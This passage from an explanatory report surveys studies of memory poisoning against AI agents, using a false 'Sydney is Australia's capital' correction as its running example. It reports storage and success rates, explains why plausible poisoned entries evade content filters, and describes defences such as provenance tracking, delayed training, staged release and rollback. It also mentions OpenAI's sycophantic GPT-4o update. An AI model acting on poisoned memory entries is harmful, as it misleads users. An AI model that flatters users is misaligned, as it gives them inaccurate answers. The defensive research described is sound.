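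*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks on three deployed assistants. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 22. Storing an entry was much easier than making it affect unrelated requests. In tests of agents carrying out actions, the system retrieved the false entry for 94 to 98% of closely related requests but only 13 to 18% of distant ones. Over all three stages, the attack succeeded on 3 to 66% of related action requests, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of distant ones.

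An entry saying that Sydney is Australia's capital would do the most harm on questions about Australia's government, and testing the agent with questions about Japan would probably not reveal the error. Training on a false statement, by contrast, can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. They completed 91 to 97% of tasks correctly when their memories were clean, but poisoned entries shifted 55 to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Entries from another agent or a tool did more damage than entries from the user. A system with shared memory should therefore check entries even when another agent wrote them.

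These results don't show how often one person's false correction would reach other users of a shared question-answering memory. That depends on whether the system shares the entry, how many people ask a related question, and whether the model relies on the entry after retrieving it. Some published success rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack with a reported storage rate above 95% was tested mostly under idealised conditions.

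Filters that look for harmful language are unlikely to solve the problem. The same paper notes that content moderation and memory cleaning had failed against that earlier attack because its entries looked plausible and harmless. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would pass such a filter too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes research on defences as limited and focused on a few known attacks.

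In a correction memory, a good warning sign is a new entry that contradicts an established one and starts to affect answers for many users. The system can stop retrieving the entry while a reviewer checks it, without deleting the record. If the memory records each entry's source, the reviewer can also find other entries from the same account and any general rules built from them.

### Catching a bad update before release

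The collapses in Kongsilp's study would have been easy to catch. On the morning test after the first night, agents that had scored about 13 before training scored between 0 and 3. Kongsilp let them continue to see what would happen. A deployed system could instead keep the previous version whenever the new one scored clearly lower.

Cursor already tests each version before release, even on its five-hour schedule. Jackson and colleagues say these tests check for significant regressions, but the fall in editing shows that some problems appear only in monitoring. Fast releases also leave little time for delayed consequences to appear. For example, a user who accepts "Sydney" today might return tomorrow after failing a quiz.

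A developer could hold accepted corrections for a week before training on them, or release the updated agent to a few users first. Waiting gives other people time to contradict a false claim and reviewers time to notice many similar messages arriving at once, but it also delays valid corrections. There is no tested waiting period for written corrections, and the right one is probably different for a correction about a country's capital than for one about a changed train timetable.

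Releasing to a small group first is not enough if the trial measures only whether users like the new version. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic update. The company later said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, give more weight to expert testers' concerns, and sometimes add an opt-in trial before launch. A trial of the Australia correction should check the answers against evidence and include users who mistakenly expect "Sydney".

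### Going back to an earlier version

The fastest way to repair a bad update is usually to restore an earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

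Retraining the agent on correct facts is a less reliable repair than restoring weights saved before it learned the false ones. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the retrained agent gave the right capitals when asked directly but could not use them in a game. Restoring the earlier weights avoids this problem.

Low-rank adapters make this easier. In Kongsilp's design, everything the agent learned was in a small adapter, so a developer could restore an earlier version of the agent by loading an earlier adapter. But the program also kept recent lessons and trained on them again each night. One collapsed agent stayed at 0 for 60 days while it retrained on its bad lessons. Restoring the adapter without removing those lessons could cause the same collapse the next night.

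The developer therefore needs to know which lessons went into each version of the agent. Suppose a false correction about Canberra entered training on 3 May and somebody discovers it on 10 May. The developer can restore the version from 2 May, remove the false correction and anything derived from it, and train again on the remaining lessons from that week. Without a record of sources, they would have to either lose a week of good corrections or keep the bad one.

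Some of the week's other lessons may also need rechecking. From 4 May onwards, the agent may have answered "Sydney" more often, and users who didn't know the capital may have thanked it. Those approvals came later and from other users, so deleting the messages of the user who made the false correction would leave them in place. Searching the accepted lessons for answers that treat Sydney as the capital would find them.
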